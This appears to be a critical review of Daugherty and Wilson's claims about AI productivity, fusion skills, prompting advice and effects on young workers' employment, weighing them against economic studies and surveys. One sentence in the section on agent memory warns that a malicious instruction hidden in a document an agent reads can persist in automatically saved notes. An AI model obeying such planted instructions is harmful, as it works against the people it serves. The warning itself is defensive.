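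Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) and *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, set out his inputs:

- AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks.
- Companies could profitably use it for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves just under 5 percent of all tasks.
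- It saves 27 percent of labor costs on each task, the average from one study of call center staff and one of white-collar tasks.
- Labor makes up 57 percent of the cost of such tasks.

Multiplying the four gives about 0.7 percent, close to Acemoglu's published ceiling of 0.66 percent for the ten-year gain in total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. His more cautious figure is 0.53 percent. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and he expects smaller savings on complex ones.

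Acemoglu's method shows why a large exposure figure can go with a small gain, but his inputs are badly out of date. The studies behind the 27 percent tested models from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 percent comes from research on computer vision rather than language. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that he claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out its most important channels. Faster research is an obvious one, because a discovery can raise productivity far beyond the task that produced it. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites the economist Charles Jones's work on "weak links", the steps in producing goods or ideas that remain hard to improve and so hold back the rest.

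A newer paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), applies the same framework with much larger savings. It extrapolates from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to an average productivity gain of 175.1 percent per task, then multiplies that by 19.9 percent and 57 percent to get 20 percent over a decade.

This estimate is too high for two reasons. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent, as if companies would use AI for every task it could affect. It also treats a 175 percent rise in productivity as a 175 percent saving in cost, which is impossible. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done in an hour cuts the labor cost of each piece of work by 64 percent. Correcting the saving lowers the estimate to about 7 percent, and restoring the 23 percent lowers it further, to below 2 percent. Better models should make AI profitable for more than 23 percent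 of exposed tasks, so a figure between 2 and 7 percent over ten years is easier to defend on this method than either 0.66 or 20 percent.

Researchers still disagree widely. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reviews a wide range of published estimates and deliberately adopts a value half of Acemoglu's. Accenture's 18 percent is possible, but it would require large gains from new products and discoveries on top of savings on existing tasks.

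### Daugherty on the gap between potential and practice

Daugherty acknowledges that companies have not yet realized this potential. He told CXOTalk in September 2025 that actual use was "still pretty light". About 15 percent of organizations had made significant progress in scaling AI somewhere in the business, roughly another third were close behind, and half were still experimenting.

Daugherty's 15 percent figure may be too high. Accenture's *The front-runners' guide to scaling AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 companies and found that 15 percent had built the capabilities they needed to scale AI, but only 8 percent were front-runners that scaled it effectively. Daugherty did not name his source, so he may have had other research in mind.

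He blamed the delay on the difficulty of the work. He said there is no "easy button" and that AI is harder to introduce than cloud computing because it changes processes and people's roles across departments. The average organization also spends half to two thirds of its technology budget keeping old systems running. That fits his advice to concentrate on a handful of uses.

When asked about an MIT study that reported a 95 percent failure rate for generative AI projects, Daugherty called the conclusion misleading and said the hundreds of projects he could see had nowhere near that failure rate. He defined failure as missing the business objectives and acknowledged that some companies never set clear ones. He gave no failure rate of his own, and the projects a senior consultant sees are unlikely to be typical.

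Daugherty's best example was an organization that introduced generative AI into customer service and raised productivity by 30 percent and its net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction, by 60 percent. He did not name the organization or explain how it had measured the gains, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known early evidence also comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which Daugherty cited that year, followed more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents still waiting for it served as the comparison group. The 14 percent gain was the average rise in issues resolved per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained little. Daugherty's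 30 percent is therefore plausible for a team with many beginners, but it is about twice the average effect.

Accenture's own test is much weaker because it relied on self-ratings and had no comparison group. Shook and Daugherty report that 53 of the company's sales staff tried generative AI tools for drafting proposals and rated their productivity 34 percent higher afterward.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in conditions closer to ordinary office work. Of more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms, half received an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software for six months. Regular users spent a few hours less on email each week, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, whereas fewer or shorter meetings require colleagues to agree. This supports Daugherty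 and Wilson's argument that companies have to redesign whole processes to get the larger gains.

Making individual workers faster does not always make a company faster. Eric Bradlow, a Wharton professor who worked with Accenture, told Lichtenberg that if one worker in a 20-step process triples their output and the next carries on as before, the bottleneck moves.

Gains can also disappear because the hours that AI frees are worth nothing to a company unless managers redirect them to useful work. The 2018 book simply assumed that managers would do so. Crowley and colleagues modeled a $60 billion company and estimated productivity gains of $1.7 billion a year once it had fully deployed AI agents. By 2028, about a third of the gains in their model were freed hours.

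Firm-level results so far are modest. In a survey of business leaders for *Generating impact*, 46 percent said AI had made little or no positive difference to profit and loss, and 31 percent said that stopping AI tomorrow would have no material effect on operations. The accompanying release, Accenture's *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026), reports that only one in ten UK organizations had scaled AI successfully. These figures are more credible than most of Accenture's because the company has little to gain from publishing them, although it does use them to argue that clients need to reorganize, which is work it sells.

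The same survey casts doubt on the people-centric scenario. For every executive who saw revenue growth as AI's greatest future benefit, two saw cost reduction as the greatest, even though Accenture's researchers estimated that the potential extra revenue was more than twice the potential labor savings.

Accenture's researchers acknowledge that by the spring of 2026 AI had not clearly accelerated productivity growth in the UK as a whole. They point out that electricity and the internet also took years of additional investment before they raised productivity. This explanation is reasonable, and few companies had redesigned their work around AI by then. But national data cannot yet clearly show whether large gains are delayed or will never come.

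## The claims about new roles and skills

In arguing for augmentation, Daugherty and Wilson assume that people will have useful work to do alongside AI and will know how to do it. They describe six roles for this work and eight "fusion skills" that it requires.

### The six roles and eight skills

Six roles fill the missing middle, three held by people and three by machines. The people are trainers, explainers and sustainers. Trainers teach an AI system its task, for instance by labeling examples or correcting answers. Explainers tell managers, customers or regulators how the system reached a result, and sustainers keep it working safely and as intended. Machines amplify what people can do, for instance by finding patterns in data that a person would miss. They also interact with staff and customers in ordinary language, and embody human abilities in robots such as the arm that lifts gears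 at BMW.

Only the three human roles are jobs. The machine roles are changes to existing jobs, such as the BMW worker's, so the publisher overstates how much new employment the scheme contains by calling the roles "entirely new". LLMs also make the human roles harder to count, because an office worker who writes a prompt, corrects the answer and explains it to a client does a little training and explaining without changing job title.

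The eight fusion skills of the 2018 edition are:

| Skill | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rehumanizing time | Spending the hours that AI frees on work that needs people |
| Responsible normalizing | Shaping how colleagues and the public understand and accept AI |
| Judgment integration | Deciding what to do when the machine is uncertain |
| Intelligent interrogation | Asking an AI system the right questions |
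| Bot-based empowerment | Using AI agents to extend one's own abilities |
| Holistic melding | Forming a good mental model of how an AI system behaves |
| Reciprocal apprenticing | Teaching AI systems while learning to work with them |
| Relentless reimagining | Redesigning processes from scratch instead of automating old ones |

Daugherty and Wilson open their 2018 chapter on these skills, which O'Reilly extracts from *Extending Human + Machine Collaboration*, with the example of a maintenance worker in a power plant. Software warns the worker about a turbine. When the worker asks for details, it reports that damage has increased fourfold and that the rotor will lose 69 percent of its useful life if this continues. In 2018 such a conversation required a specialized industrial system. LLMs have since made it possible in almost any office, so the skill of asking good questions is now relevant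 to far more people.

### Three skills for working with LLMs

In *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, Wilson and Daugherty pick three of the eight skills for people who use LLMs: intelligent interrogation, judgment integration and reciprocal apprenticing. They argue that most employees write prompts ad hoc and get unreliable results on complex tasks.

Their simplest example of intelligent interrogation is a budget question. A department has $500,000, has spent 20 percent on equipment, has allocated 30 percent for a new hire and receives another $50,000. The manager ends the prompt with "Let's think step by step." The model subtracts $100,000 and $150,000, then adds $50,000 to get $300,000. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to set out its reasoning before it answers. The manager can use the visible steps to check both the arithmetic and how the model interpreted the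 question. Here it took 30 percent of the original budget, but taking 30 percent of what remained after the equipment would have given $330,000.

For judgment integration, they imagine a scientist who uses ChatGPT for a series of calculations toward a new polymer and finds an error in one step. Asking ChatGPT to retry repeatedly tends to make the answers worse, so she has another model, Claude, break that step into smaller problems and gives the result back to ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to repair an error, but she has to find the error first, so chemistry is the most important skill in this example. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule an AI system.

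Wilson and Daugherty illustrate reciprocal apprenticing with a sales leader at a software company who wants to predict demand for licenses. He gives an LLM past sales figures and asks for a forecast. He then adds data on customers' upgrades and budgets, asks about seasonal effects, and supplies statistics from marketing reports. They write that the LLM gives better answers as it "accumulates more experience" with the company's sales process.

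### The figures of 43 and 99 percent

Wilson and Daugherty support this advice with published research, but they misreport one of their most striking figures and stretch another.

They write that GPT-4 assistants with detailed instructions to act as "superforecasters" made predictions 43 percent more accurate than those of LLMs without such instructions. The figure comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), which measured the accuracy of people rather than LLMs. The researchers, who included the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock, asked 991 participants six questions about the following weeks, such as where the Dow Jones Transportation Average would close. Some participants could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant, while a control group had an older, weaker model. The participants with the GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 43 percent more accurate than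 the control group's.

The 43 percent figure is also the most favorable one. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, access to an assistant improved accuracy by 23 percent. The figure rose to 43 percent only when they left out one question with unusual results. With that question left out, a second assistant, designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen, improved forecasts by 28 percent. Much of the gain therefore probably came from using a better model, or from thinking the question through in conversation, rather than from good instructions. No group used GPT-4 Turbo without special instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much the instructions added.

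Wilson and Daugherty misreport the result as a way to get more accurate predictions from a machine. It is evidence that AI can improve human judgment, which would have supported their case better.

The other figure concerns "least-to-most" prompting, in which a model divides a hard problem into easier ones and uses each answer to solve the next. Wilson and Daugherty write that it raises accuracy from 16 to 99 percent, but they don't say on what task. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports that result for a version of GPT-3, the generation before ChatGPT, on a test called SCAN. SCAN requires a model to translate commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK.

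The 16 percent was the score with chain-of-thought prompting, which Wilson and Daugherty recommend earlier in the same article. On this test, the technique did no better than showing the model examples without reasoning. The gain from least-to-most prompting was also smaller on another task, joining the last letters of 12 words, where accuracy rose from about 32 to 74 percent.

Wilson and Daugherty apply the method to a marketing manager at a fitnesswear brand, who has an LLM work through the audience, the message, the channels and the budget in that order. Dividing up the problem may well help him. But SCAN has a small vocabulary and one right answer to each command, and Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 examples intended to cover everything the commands could mean. A marketing plan has none of these features, so the 99 percent result can't be used to estimate how much the method would improve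 one.

### What a model keeps from a prompt

Wilson and Daugherty repeatedly describe prompting as training the model, which is misleading. Training sets an LLM's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Examples in a prompt go into the context window, the text that the model can take into account as it writes. They can change the answer a great deal, but this "in-context learning" leaves the parameters fixed, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) explains. The sales leader's LLM answers better because it has more relevant information in its context window, not because it has gained experience.

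Wilson and Daugherty know this, since they mention that in-context learning avoids the work of adjusting parameters. But they blur the distinction when they give another example of training, an experiment in which two MIT researchers fine-tuned a model on the structure of DNA. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the parameters. They also write that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds information to a model's "training sources", but RAG looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.

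A manager who believes the model is learning may expect it to remember next month what an employee told it today. Memory features have made that expectation more reasonable. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so the sales leader may no longer have to explain his business each time. But this kind of memory works by looking up stored information. Each session still begins from the same frozen parameters, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out.

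Notes can also be incomplete or harmful. *Continual Learning in Transition* warns that condensing them can undo an improvement when the summary omits the reason for it. If an agent saves notes automatically, a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads may keep affecting its work after that session ends. Employees who teach an AI system this way therefore need to check what it has stored.

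Chats can also affect a model's parameters if they are used for training. OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts. When it does train on an employee's chats, the employee is contributing to a general model rather than training an apprentice for the company.

### How the prompting advice has lasted

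The article's most famous piece of advice, to ask a model to think step by step, dated quickly because newer "reasoning models" work through a problem internally before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini, says this instruction is unnecessary and can sometimes make the results worse. The guide also suggests trying a prompt without examples first. It still recommends stating the goal and any constraints precisely, which is close to Wilson and Daugherty's more general advice to give the model context.

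Chain-of-thought prompting was never as broadly useful as Daugherty and Wilson suggested. They write that the phrase "Let's think step by step" can more than triple accuracy on tasks "from math to strategic reasoning". Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. They found strong benefits mainly in math and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. Worked examples have also become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they mostly helped strong models format their answers correctly and did not improve the models' reasoning.

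The decline is uneven. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models on 218 programming tasks. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gains from structured prompts shrank or became losses, but the newer of two small Qwen models still benefited substantially from some techniques. All of these models were old by 2026, so the study is better evidence that prompting advice goes out of date than of what works now. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that the step-by-step instruction can still produce visible reasoning when a user has switched off a model's built-in thinking, although visible reasoning is not necessarily more accurate.

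Wilson and Daugherty expected the next step to be chain-of-thought prompting for agents, but giving agents written know-how is the better-supported technique. Companies can package instructions, scripts and reference files as a "skill" that an agent opens when it needs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent without changing the models' parameters. On office tasks, it rose from 40.5 to 53 percent.

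In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own packages before starting. The agents then did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no package. This is the best support for reciprocal apprenticing, at least in the modest sense that an expert can improve an AI system's work by writing down how to do the job.

By October 2026 agents could do some of that teaching themselves. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly test a package, study the failures and rewrite it. The resulting packages had a success rate of 60.7 percent on 83 of the tasks, compared with 56.4 percent for those prepared by people. The method requires an automatic check of whether the agent has succeeded, which much office work lacks. Where such a check exists, a company can begin to automate the expert's teaching as well as the task, much as Raisch and Krakowski's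 argument implies.

### The training gap

Employers seem to have been slow to teach these skills. In Wilson and Daugherty's 2024 survey, 94 percent of professionals said they were ready to learn, but only 5 percent had employers that trained staff on a significant scale. The contrast is a little exaggerated, because it is easy to say one is ready to learn, while "significant scale" is a demanding standard for an employer. Wilson and Daugherty also do not explain how Accenture chose the respondents, though the gap would still be wide even if the figures contained a large error.

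Daugherty advises companies to invest more in people than in technology. This advice fits the evidence that good results depend on the user's judgment and on redesigned processes. The article is less demanding of employers. It tells readers to take the initiative by enrolling in online courses and pushing their companies for more training.

What they study matters as much as how long they spend on it. A course built around particular phrases would have been out of date within a year or two. Practice in checking AI output in one's own field should stay useful for longer. So should practice in writing down how an expert does a job, although the results of Tao and colleagues suggest that it may lose some of its value.

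### Whether the new jobs appeared

Some of the predicted work exists. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. About 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as AI data labeler or AI compliance specialist. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI, including their own AI skills, with a promotion.

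The two example jobs match Daugherty and Wilson's scheme well, since labeling data is a form of training and a compliance specialist explains and sustains AI systems. But the 6 percent is only about 75 people in the sample. Applied to the US workforce, it would mean more than nine million entirely new jobs, which is hard to believe. Some respondents probably counted familiar jobs that now involve AI. The survey also doesn't show pay or job security, and labeling data can be a very different job from the skilled training role that the book suggests.

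The prospects for prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for AI models, look weaker. Newer models need fewer special techniques, and agents can improve some of their own instructions. Prompt writing may continue as part of other jobs, which would fit the idea of fusion skills better than that of new roles.

The survey cannot count people whom companies never hired. For young workers, that may be the larger effect.

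### Employment among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from the company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It found no widespread job losses from AI. Total employment at the firms in the records rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. So far, this supports Daugherty and Wilson's claim that jobs did not disappear.

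Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer people, rather than because more workers left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

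Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used queries to Anthropic's model Claude to compare occupations by how people use AI in them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complemented workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This is close to a direct test of the book's central distinction between automation and augmentation, and it supports Daugherty and Wilson's view that augmentation is better for workers. But it also suggests that many companies are not choosing augmentation for their youngest staff.

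The result does not prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

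Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment. This is compatible with a fall in graduate employment in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop after failing to find one in programming is not counted as unemployed.

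A possible explanation for the age gap suggests a problem for judgment integration. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between textbook knowledge and knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on the first kind and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on the second. The experienced workers have the judgment that Wilson and Daugherty want people to bring to AI, but they acquired it partly by doing junior work. Companies that stop hiring juniors may later run short of people who can tell when an AI system is wrong.

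Customer service is a hard case for the book. AI assistants have some of their best-documented benefits there, and novice support agents who had one resolved about a third more issues per hour. Yet SIEPR lists customer service among the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen notably, while employment of older workers was stable or growing. If each novice can handle more customers, a company needs fewer novices unless inquiries also increase.
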